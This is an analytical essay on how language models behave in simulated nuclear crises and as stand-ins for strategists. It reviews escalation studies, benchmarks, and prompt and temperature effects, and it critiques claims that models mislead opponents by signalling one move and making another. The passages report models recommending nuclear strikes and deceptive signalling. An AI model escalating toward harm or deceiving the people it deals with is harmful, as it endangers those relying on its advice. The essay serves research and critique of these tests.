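Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the study, summed up her experiments to Politico by saying, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay." The Decoder quotes the remark, and OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* links it to the same five models. The comparison with LeMay, who wanted to bomb Cuba in 1962, fits GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base much better than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

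The remark is more useful as a warning about personas. If a model always plays LeMay, a simulated LeMay will seem faithful by accident, while a simulated Kennedy or McNamara will recommend the air strike that the real one rejected. Rivera and colleagues' games could not test this, because the prompts described nations and their goals but no leader's temperament. The tendency to escalate may also be easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in another study's wargame with two simple, non-technical interventions.

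### A nuclear crisis between two models

The games in *AI Arms and Influence* include descriptions of the leaders. Payne ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. State Alpha had the stronger nuclear forces, and State Beta had the larger army.

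In each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then chooses a signal, which is a public statement of what it intends to do, and an action, which may be different. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 possible actions form an escalation ladder:

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
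| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, forward deployment, a test explosion and a direct threat |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland military base, then several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy major cities, then a final warning |
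| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war, with attacks on the capital and population centres |

The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values. The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

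No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing, and only 6.9% of the models' choices were returns to pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain some of it, because a player who acts lower on the escalation ladder than the opponent loses ground. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

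### What happened in 95% of the games

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the study led to alarming headlines, but reports differ on what its best-known figure measures. According to the King's College London headline, the models chose nuclear signalling in 95% of the crises, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that they used nuclear weapons in 95%.

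The paper reports 95%, or 20 of 21 games, for two different measures. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, at 125 or above, in 95% of games, and at least one side did so in every game. In addition, 95% of games included at least one action at 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went above 125.

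However, the second figure also makes nuclear use look more certain than it is, because "450 or above" includes the threats at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Payne reports three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three of the 20 games could have qualified through threats alone. At least 17 of the 21 games (81%) therefore included a nuclear strike. Some of those strikes may have been accidents, since Payne's counts include actions that the simulation raised to a higher level.

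Nuclear use also looks more common when counted by game than by decision. By one of Payne's counts, the models chose 450 or above only 28 times before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%. On most turns, the models stayed below the nuclear threshold or went no further than signals and threats.

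All-out war was much rarer still. Only three actions reached 1000, and two of them were accidents that raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt warned that the side striking first would probably survive and the other would be annihilated. Claude was more sceptical when it played this scenario. It pointed out that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable, opened by returning to pre-crisis positions, and eventually won.

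Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, writes that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a tactical nuclear strike, but in the full paper that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. By any of these figures, nuclear escalation rarely made the other side back down.

Other games have been more peaceful. In the first game that League and Dawson (2026) describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two AI-run nuclear powers with a border dispute staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

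### Deadlines and opponents

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, while twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The models responded very differently:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
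| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

(The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline, going to 450 or above in all eight of its appearances with one, compared with one of six without. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

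The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes. In one, defeat meant the overthrow of the government, and the prompt included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario. A deadline also changes which moves make sense, since nobody can retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had the same attitude to risk throughout, but more reason to gamble near a deadline. Either way, a simulated leader that seems cautious in tests of an open-ended crisis may be far more aggressive in one that is about to end.

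The results also depended on the opponent, even when the military forces and stakes were the same. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns, while GPT-5.2 against itself was the 40-turn game that never passed 125. So if a planner has the same model play both sides of a crisis, the result may depend on how that model reacts to itself, which is weak evidence of how two real governments would interact.

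### Signals and actions

Payne tried to measure deception by comparing the models' signals with their actions. The two matched about 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

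The measure may make this pattern look stronger than it is. It counts a match when the signal and the action are within 50 points, but the lower rungs are close together and the upper ones far apart. A model that announces sanctions (30) and then launches a ground offensive (70) would therefore count as honest, while one that announces a tactical strike (450) and then attacks a homeland base (575) would count as dishonest.

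The timing of the signals also limits what they can show. As Payne describes the procedure, each side sees the other's signal only after both have acted, so a signal can mislead the opponent about later turns but not the current one. In the best-known example, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had signalled exactly the action it chose on that turn, and an accident then turned it into all-out war. The strikes did surprise Gemini, which had predicted a conventional attack, but the record does not show that GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise.

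### The president and the premier

Payne's prompts give personas to two fictional leaders. President Alpha is young, intellectual and cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Premier Beta is unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. They resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Each side also receives an intelligence assessment of the other side's leader.

The profiles clearly influenced how the models wrote. Gemini, playing the premier, described its "reputation for unpredictability" as a tool, and Claude referred to its own cunning and pragmatic nature. Payne's description of Gemini as a "madman" may therefore partly reflect the prompt, which had called the premier unpredictable. GPT-5.2 also based its view of Gemini as erratic on the leadership profile, so that view isn't independent evidence of how Gemini plays.

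It is much less clear that the profiles influenced what the models did. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, but he does not give separate results for the president and the premier. He also did not run games with the profiles removed or swapped. That would have been a better test, because the two leaders also differ in their armed forces, and State Alpha is always the aggressor.

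In two games where a single model controlled both leaders, the model's own habits and the situation seem to have outweighed the leaders' profiles. In GPT-5.2's game, the supposedly reckless premier never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. On turn 7 of Claude's game, the cautious president threatened to destroy the premier's cities, while the risk-tolerant premier chose a lesser nuclear threat. These are only two games, though, and Claude's president had a strong reason to act, since the scenario called for him to challenge a declining rival whose army was larger than his.

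Payne's profiles should be easier for a model to follow than the pacifist and sociopath labels that Lamparth and colleagues tested, because the profiles describe the person who makes the decision rather than members of a team. If the stated risk tolerance still has little effect on the model's decisions, adding a biography to a prompt will not be enough to simulate a particular leader.

### Changing the country

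A larger set of tests shows that models' recommendations do depend on who is making the decision, at least when the prompt names a real country. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 76 escalation scenarios, each repeated with different nuclear-armed states in the same role. In one, an enemy has destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. For each prompt, the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times.

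On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of their answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. France was close to Russia, and China was just below the United Kingdom, so the ranking does not simply separate Western countries from the rest. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

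Changing the country's name affected the models' choices more than adding sentences that described the crisis as a threat to national survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. Those sentences increased the share of nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. The models' advice therefore depended a good deal on which country they were advising, and was not always as hawkish as LeMay's.

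Jensen and colleagues have no human answers against which to check the accuracy of the differences, and they warn against treating them as bias. The differences may partly reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan's threatens early nuclear use and, in a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the models may also be relying on a stereotype of North Korea as reckless. The same words can also describe different situations, since losing half of a small arsenal is probably more alarming than losing half of a large one. Because the prompt asks for advice to a country, a high figure for North Korea is not a prediction of what Kim Jong Un would do.

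The answers also varied a lot when nothing in the scenario changed. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. That rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A user who runs a simulated leader only once could easily mistake random variation for the leader's disposition. If the model threatens nuclear force in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it.

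A model's caution in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should build them, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time. Like people's attitudes to risk, the models' attitudes to nuclear weapons seem to depend on the kind of choice they face.

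Jensen also led an earlier project, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which covered the use of force more generally and produced a different ranking. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models in that project recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, the United Kingdom and France than for China and Russia. In two-option scenarios, no model recommended force for China, India or Russia more than half the time.

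The United States therefore received some of the most forceful advice in the earlier benchmark and the fewest nuclear recommendations in the later one. This contrast could reflect differences between the models tested, since the *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) covers older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could also be realistic, because a country with strong conventional forces has less need for nuclear threats. Either way, anyone simulating an American president would need to test the simulated president's use of conventional force and nuclear threats separately, because a model could exaggerate one and understate the other.

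## Experiments and arguments on why models escalate

The escalation in these wargames could come from the models, from the games, or from both. If it comes from a model, it will affect every strategist the model plays, cautious or bold, but escalation caused by one game's rules may disappear when the same simulated strategist faces a different crisis. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider on her own experiments: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that researchers don't really know why.

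### Training text

Language models learn from published writing, and Panda and Reddie argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about coercion. Classic authors such as Herman Kahn and the American economist Thomas Schelling analysed how states use threats and commitments to get their way. Research on nuclear decisions also tends to start with someone already considering a strike. Strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with defeat in a conventional one. A model that continues a crisis in the way most typical of this writing would therefore tend to escalate.

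Official statements make the record more lopsided. Deterrence depends on adversaries believing a threat, so governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials mostly discuss their doubts in private. This especially affects simulations of leaders, because persona prompts often draw on speeches, and a leader who bluffed for years would sound bolder in them than he was.

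Panda and Reddie admit that it is very uncertain how models weigh all this, and they offer no experiment. Earlier results only partly support their explanation. In Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, GPT-4-Base took about 20 nuclear actions per game, while GPT-4, which had further safety training, took none. So the training text may encourage escalation, but it doesn't determine what the finished model does. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne suggests that further training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which gave way when the game had a deadline.

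A direct test would train two copies of a small model on the same text, but add thousands of accounts of ceasefires and negotiated settlements to the training text of one copy. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. An easier test is to change the language of the prompt, since each language has its own body of writing. League and Dawson suggest trying Mandarin and Russian, and cite research in which models gave answers more favourable to a government when prompted in the language of a country with tight press controls. In Payne's earlier experiment on risk, when the prompt for a border dispute described gains, models chose the safe option less often in French than in English. But translation also changes the exact wording, which can affect the answers by itself.

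Models may sometimes escalate because they are repeating history. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. This differs from a general preference for force, because a model that repeats history will also repeat restrained decisions, such as Kennedy's blockade of Cuba. League and Dawson propose starting from an exact historical scenario and changing it step by step to find where the model stops following the record.

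Models may also escalate because they do not understand stakes as people do, a suggestion Futurism attributes to the nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao. If so, raising the stakes should have little effect on them. In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, the sentences that raised the stakes added at most 8 percentage points to the share of nuclear choices. This supports the suggestion only weakly, since nobody knows how much those sentences would have changed human advisers' choices.

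### Goals and rules

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think the game's objectives may cause the escalation. In their first game, which had nuclear demonstrations but no war, the two sides (Red and Blue) chose their own aims. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the military balance slightly in its favour. Both sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

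League and Dawson's setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which one mattered. Their players had no set goals at first, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The third version suggests that the goal mattered, because the players could still write their own moves, but the sample is tiny. League and Dawson describe it in one place as a few runs of each version and in another as a three-run study. Suppose the second and third versions were each run three times, and nuclear weapons were used only in the three games where Red had the goal. If the goal made no difference, all three of those games would still fall in the third version by chance one time in 20. With one run of each version, ordinary variation between runs could easily explain the result.

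A goal is also not enough by itself to make every model use nuclear weapons. The nations in Rivera and colleagues' simulations had goals and a menu of actions, yet GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear one. A model that takes more risks after an order to win is not necessarily biased, because a human commander would probably do the same. To show whether the model overreacts, a study would need a human group with the same instructions.

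Edward Geist, a senior policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, has made a similar criticism of Payne's games. According to Uncrowned Armory, he said the results may come from how Payne built the simulation rather than from anything inherent in the models. The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) reports that he thought the simulator strongly encouraged escalation.

The rules support him. Suppose the opponent starts an all-out conventional war, which has a value of 100 on Payne's ladder. A player who responds with sanctions (30) is 70 points lower and loses ground in proportion, while one who responds with nuclear signalling (125) is 25 points higher and gains ground. Heavier fighting wears down both sides' forces, which is a reason for restraint. But one side's gain is always the other's loss, and the listed endings are an outright win, a surrender, mutual all-out nuclear war and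 the turn limit, with no negotiated settlement that leaves both sides better off. A model that didn't know the scoring rule could still work out much of it, because each player saw the actions and results of earlier turns.

Accidents in the game could only escalate the conflict. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the two accidental all-out wars ended the game before the player responsible could react. It also criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000" (all-out war) when accidents had caused both wars.

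Payne does not appear to have replied to Geist directly. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne notes that the concessions on the menu went unused and that the prompts reminded the models how devastating all-out nuclear war would be. These points show that the models could have backed down, but not that the game gave them a good reason to.

His paper has a stronger argument, which he uses to answer a different criticism, that the Cold War setting had primed the models. The models played very differently under the same rules and profiles. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action was less than half as high as Claude's, so the rules did not force the models to escalate. However, GPT-5.2 lost all of those games against other models because of its restraint. Most likely, the rules rewarded escalation and the models differed in how strongly they responded to the reward. Rerunning the games with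 a rule that lets both sides gain from a settlement would show how much of the nuclear use depends on the scoring.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

A model's tendency to escalate is not fixed if a few words in a prompt can greatly reduce it. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a partial copy of Rivera and colleagues' wargame. In each game, a small open model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations for 14 days in the neutral scenario. They ran ten games for each version of the setup.

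One change was to the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at 1 it picks less likely words more often. The other changes added short passages to a prompt of about 1,800 words. The first summarised research on escalation in about 50 words, including the point that adversaries may misread military moves. The other two were instructions to write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing the model's objectives against the risk of provoking the adversary and the other about strategies for de-escalation.

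| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The default games included about six nuclear actions in total across the ten runs, and the games with thoughts on de-escalation included none. Escalation still increased over time. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 by default, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with thoughts on de-escalation.

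The effect of temperature may come partly from the scoring, which gives rare extreme actions a very high weight. Suppose a model postures 95 times out of 100, scoring 4 each time, and launches a nuclear strike the other five times, scoring 60 each time. Its average is 6.8. If a lower temperature removes only the five strikes, the average falls by 41% to 4, although the model's typical choice hasn't changed. Scoring does not explain the whole effect, because posturing also fell by more than 40% in Elbaum and Panter's games. A lower temperature should not be expected to reduce escalation in every model, because a model whose most likely move is an attack will attack more reliably when its choices are less random.

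If models escalate because their training text included too little about the dangers of escalation, then telling them about those dangers should help. The research summary barely lowered the score, while an instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by more than half. Perhaps the model had already learned about the dangers, but nothing in the default prompt led it to use that knowledge. However, the summary was only fifty words long, and a longer text with worked examples of settlements might lower the score further.

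Elbaum and Panter describe the experiment as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the models in the original study. But the small model's default score of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.8 and far below GPT-3.5's 20.9, if the two studies' averages are comparable. They tested only one model, so the size of the effects could be quite different in a current model.

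Reducing escalation can make a simulation of a strategist less faithful. An instruction to think about de-escalation would probably calm a simulated LeMay as well as a simulated Kennedy, and a calm LeMay would be a poor imitation. Elbaum and Panter recognise that escalation is sometimes desirable and recommend adjusting models to the user's needs. In a faithful simulation, the instruction would have the same effect on the model as a similar reminder would have on the real person. Nobody has measured that effect for LeMay, and it would be impossible to measure for most leaders.

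### Rewording the crisis

Elbaum and Panter deliberately changed what the prompt asked for, but users also vary prompts unintentionally, since two officers will describe the same crisis in different words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) studied how much such differences in wording affect models' free-form recommendations. They used a slightly modified version of the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had given to national security experts.

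They compared answers with BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and subtracted the result from 1 to get an inconsistency score. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the values in between, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 as the level at which two answers differ at least somewhat in substance.

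The first experiment gave each of five models the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, compared all 190 pairs of answers, and repeated this 20 times per model. All five models' answers differed by much more than rewording alone would produce. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing the damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second proposed a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences, and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons.

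The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning, testing only the four OpenAI models. The answers varied less than in the first experiment but still more than answers with the same meaning should. For three of the models, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. When the researchers changed the crisis, the model's role and the country making the decision, inconsistency for most models rose to about what a temperature between 0.6 and 0.8 causes. This inconsistency is less clearly an error, because a different crisis may call for a different response.

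Shrivastava and colleagues write in their abstract that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. Their detailed results support this only for low temperatures or for larger changes to the prompt. Still, a user cannot make a model's advice stable just by lowering the temperature.

Inconsistency is also different from escalation. Two answers can propose different measures and be equally hawkish, or differ by a single word, "strike" instead of "wait", and differ greatly in how hawkish they are. Replacing country names with colours did not significantly change inconsistency for most of the models, but the names could make every answer more aggressive without making the answers more varied. Jensen and colleagues measured the choices themselves and found that the country's name had a considerable effect.

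### Separating the goal from the menu

League and Dawson propose an experiment to answer the question their own games raised. It would use a single scenario and one fixed version of one model, so that a software update could not change the results halfway through. The researchers would vary whether the game gives a player a goal and whether the players choose from a menu or write their own moves. This gives four combinations, and League and Dawson estimate a few hundred runs would be enough.

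The invented figures below are the percentages of games with nuclear use that different explanations might predict:

| Cause of escalation | No goal, free-form moves | No goal, menu | Goal, free-form moves | Goal, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The goal | 5% | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| The menu | 5% | 75% | 5% | 75% |
| Only the two together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 75% |
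| Some of each | 5% | 15% | 35% | 75% |

League and Dawson's first game corresponds to the first column of figures, and Payne's games correspond to the last. The rate rises from 5% to 75% between those columns in each of the last four rows, so comparing these games cannot distinguish between those rows. The third game belongs in the column for a goal with free-form moves. Nuclear use in that game is evidence against the menu being the only cause and against escalation needing both the goal and the menu, although a few runs can't settle the question. Neither League and Dawson's games nor Payne's combined a menu with players who set their own aims.

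In the last row, adding a goal raises nuclear use by 30 percentage points with free-form moves (from 5% to 35%) and by 60 points with a menu (from 15% to 75%), an average of 45 points. Replacing free-form moves with a menu raises nuclear use by 10 points without a goal and by 40 points with one, an average of 25.

The interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other:

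(75 − 15) − (35 − 5) = 30 points

A goal therefore increases escalation more when the game also offers a menu of actions, perhaps because listing a nuclear strike makes it look like a normal way to reach the goal. When the interaction is this large, average effects can be misleading. In the row where escalation needs both factors, each has an average effect of 35 points but no effect by itself.

With 100 games per combination, the interaction in the last row would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. With three, the margin would be far larger than the interaction.

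Free-form moves in this experiment would require an umpire to decide what happens, and Matlin warns that the umpire's rulings can themselves cause escalation. People who don't know which version of the game a move came from should therefore rate it before the umpire rules on it. Given Shrivastava and colleagues' results, each version of the prompt should also be worded in several ways, so that the apparent effect of a goal does not depend on one sentence. Including a peaceful goal, such as keeping the border open to trade, would also help. If nuclear use stays at 5% with that goal, the instruction to prevail over the other side causes the escalation, not simply having a goal.

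### Changing the person

The four combinations could explain why models escalate without showing whether they simulate individuals faithfully. To test that, researchers need to change the target person while keeping the game the same. Payne cites the models' consistent styles across both leaders as evidence that the Cold War roles did not drive his results. This eases concern about the historical setting, but it is a bad sign for anyone who wants the models to play the president and the premier differently.

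A better test would use two serving officers who agree to take part. Each officer, and a simulation of each, would advise on the same 40 short crises without a set goal, and on another 40 with an order to resolve the dispute on their country's terms. The forces, the menu and the intelligence reports would be the same for both officers. These are invented results for how often each recommends force:

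| Adviser and instructions | Cautious officer | Bold officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no goal | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Simulated, no goal | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Real, with a goal | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Simulated, with a goal | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

Without a goal, the simulated officers recommend force 35% of the time on average, the same as the real officers. They show no overall bias toward escalation, but they are too alike. Adding the goal makes the two real officers 15 and 25 percentage points more likely to recommend force, and the simulated ones 55 and 50 points more likely. The simulation therefore exaggerates the effect of the goal and almost erases the difference between the two officers.

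A researcher can't correct this simulation by measuring the error on a few officers and subtracting it for the rest, because the error differs from officer to officer. When given a goal, the simulated officers are 32.5 points too aggressive on average. Subtracting that amount leaves them at 52.5% and 57.5%, while the real figures are 35% and 75%. The corrected simulation would still hide that one officer is far more likely than the other to recommend force.

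## Using simulated strategists as advisors

A simulation that misjudges a strategist can still be useful, depending on what people ask of it. Payne told Axios that language models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". A simulated strategist could do this in three ways, which need very different amounts of fidelity:

| Use | Typical question | What the simulation has to get right |
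|---|---|---|
| Predicting an adversary | Will this premier run the blockade? | That person's choice in a new situation |
| Taking counsel from an admired strategist | What would Eisenhower advise? | The quality of the advice, and enough of Eisenhower's thinking to justify using his name |
| Generating options and objections | What has our plan overlooked? | An occasional idea that is worth the staff's time |

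### Predicting an adversary

Governments usually rely on human experts to play an adversary. Wolfe notes that this takes a lot of resources, is hard to scale, and depends on which analysts are available and what biases they have. A simulation is cheap and produces answers within minutes. An agency could run one for every foreign leader of interest, which is presumably part of the appeal of the CIA's chatbot.

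But prediction also requires the most fidelity, because a small error in a probability can reverse a decision. Suppose a government is deciding whether to reinforce a border garrison. Reinforcing costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 if the adversary attacked, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%. The adversary's simulated premier attacks in 3% of runs, but the real chance is 10%. The simulation is only 7 percentage points off and correctly shows that an attack is unlikely, yet a government relying on it would wrongly decide not to reinforce.

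Running a simulation more times doesn't correct its bias. If a simulated leader threatens force 60% of the time and the real chance is 30%, ten runs will give an estimate of about 60% with a margin of error of 30 points. A thousand runs will cut the margin to 3 points and make the user more confident in the wrong figure.

Simulations may also be least accurate about big moves, which a government most needs to be warned about. The simulated interest-rate committee usually got the direction of policy right but underestimated the biggest moves. Persona prompts also often draw on public statements, so a hostile leader who knew about the simulation could write some of his speeches to mislead its users.

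### Taking counsel from an admired strategist

A simulated Eisenhower can give a president useful advice even if the real Eisenhower would have disagreed with it, though a perfect imitation can still give bad advice. The simulation is available at any hour, unlike the few living people with comparable experience.

A user can judge a model's advice by the argument for it, even if that argument had little to do with how the model reached its answer, whereas a prediction would be less reliable in that case. In Wolfe's Arctic wargame, the AI's short rationales tended to describe what a move accomplished without explaining why it was better than the alternatives. Wolfe recommends requiring the AI to list the options it rejected and explain why, which would make its advice easier to judge.

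A model's tendency to escalate is also easier to handle when the aim is good advice. Elbaum and Panter tested an instruction to think about de-escalation. That instruction would make a simulation of LeMay less faithful, but someone who only wants sound advice can add it and see whether the advice improves.

The main danger of a simulated strategist is that the name adds authority without necessarily adding judgement. An officer who would overrule a chatbot may hesitate to overrule a simulated Eisenhower. People admire great strategists largely for how they handled situations without a clear precedent, and a simulation is least likely to reproduce that. Users can check what the persona contributes by asking the same model for advice without it. If officers rate the two sets of advice equally without knowing which is which, the name only makes the advice more persuasive.

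The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz valued *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop this ability through practice, and that AI erodes it over time by encouraging them to defer instead of judging for themselves. They offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and the effect probably depends on when an officer consults the simulation. An officer who decides first gets more practice than one who consults the simulation first.

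### Generating options and objections

Fidelity matters least when people use a simulated strategist to find gaps in a plan, because they can judge each suggestion for themselves. In Wolfe's game, the AI playing Russia invented a legal framework to justify the drilling platform. The framework had no real legal basis, but it was plausible enough that the NATO attachés debated how to challenge it in public. The debate was useful practice whether or not the real Russian government would have made the same claim.

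Many runs are also more valuable here than in prediction. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of raising an objection that the staff had missed. The chance that 50 independent runs raise at least one is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The real figure would be lower because runs of one model tend to repeat the same ideas, and somebody has to read all 50 lists. Still, Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, points out that human games are normally run only once or twice. An AI can play a scenario thousands of times before the human players arrive, so the humans can concentrate on its most interesting versions.

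Seminars at the US Army War College have also tried using language models to speed up the routine work of ruling on players' moves, according to War Room (2026), which says this could free instructors to focus on their students. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people take part, including academics and ordinary citizens, and so bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy.

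That diversity could shrink again if everyone consults the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models leave fewer people able to notice what the models miss. Reviewing a model's suggestions lets staff reject bad ones, but it doesn't show them which options the model left out. They should therefore list their own options before reading the model's.

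People's ability to check suggestions also depends on the subject. According to a commentary in Defense One (2025), AI is relatively sound for familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when the system is completely new and the problem is poorly understood. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) leaves people to decide which findings are real insights and which result from the game's design.

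### The dispute over AI players

Cohen doubts that language models will ever run a matrix wargame as well as a professional. In a matrix wargame, players propose actions and argue about what would happen, instead of following fixed rules. She argues that the best designers care more about how players reach decisions than who wins. She writes that a model optimizes for the best output, while people play to survive and balance their own interests against a general need for stability. People also forget, and even a very well-informed policy expert draws on far less information than a model.

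These differences add to her broader argument that a model would miss how weird people are, including the grudges they bring to a game.

This is a serious objection to predicting an adversary, although researchers could address parts of it. They can limit what a simulated minister knows by supplying only the reports that the real minister read, but it is much harder to make a model ignore what it learned in training. They can describe a grudge in the prompt if they know about it. If they don't, a human analyst would miss it too, so the simulation should be judged on whether it accounts for people's oddities worse than the analyst does. Cohen's argument is much weaker against using a model to find objections to a plan, because an objection can be useful even if no human player would have raised it.

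A critique of Payne's nuclear games, published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, argues that models playing wargames produce data about models. It defines wargaming as a way to study how people think under strategic conditions, so it regards calling such games wargaming as a category error.

League and Dawson defend AI players in another War on the Rocks article, partly by pointing out flaws in human games. Players' backgrounds produce biases that are hard to measure, their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and games push them to act when real leaders might wait. League and Dawson argue that even a well-funded programme could not run enough human games to account for all this, and that AI players could make the necessary experiments possible.

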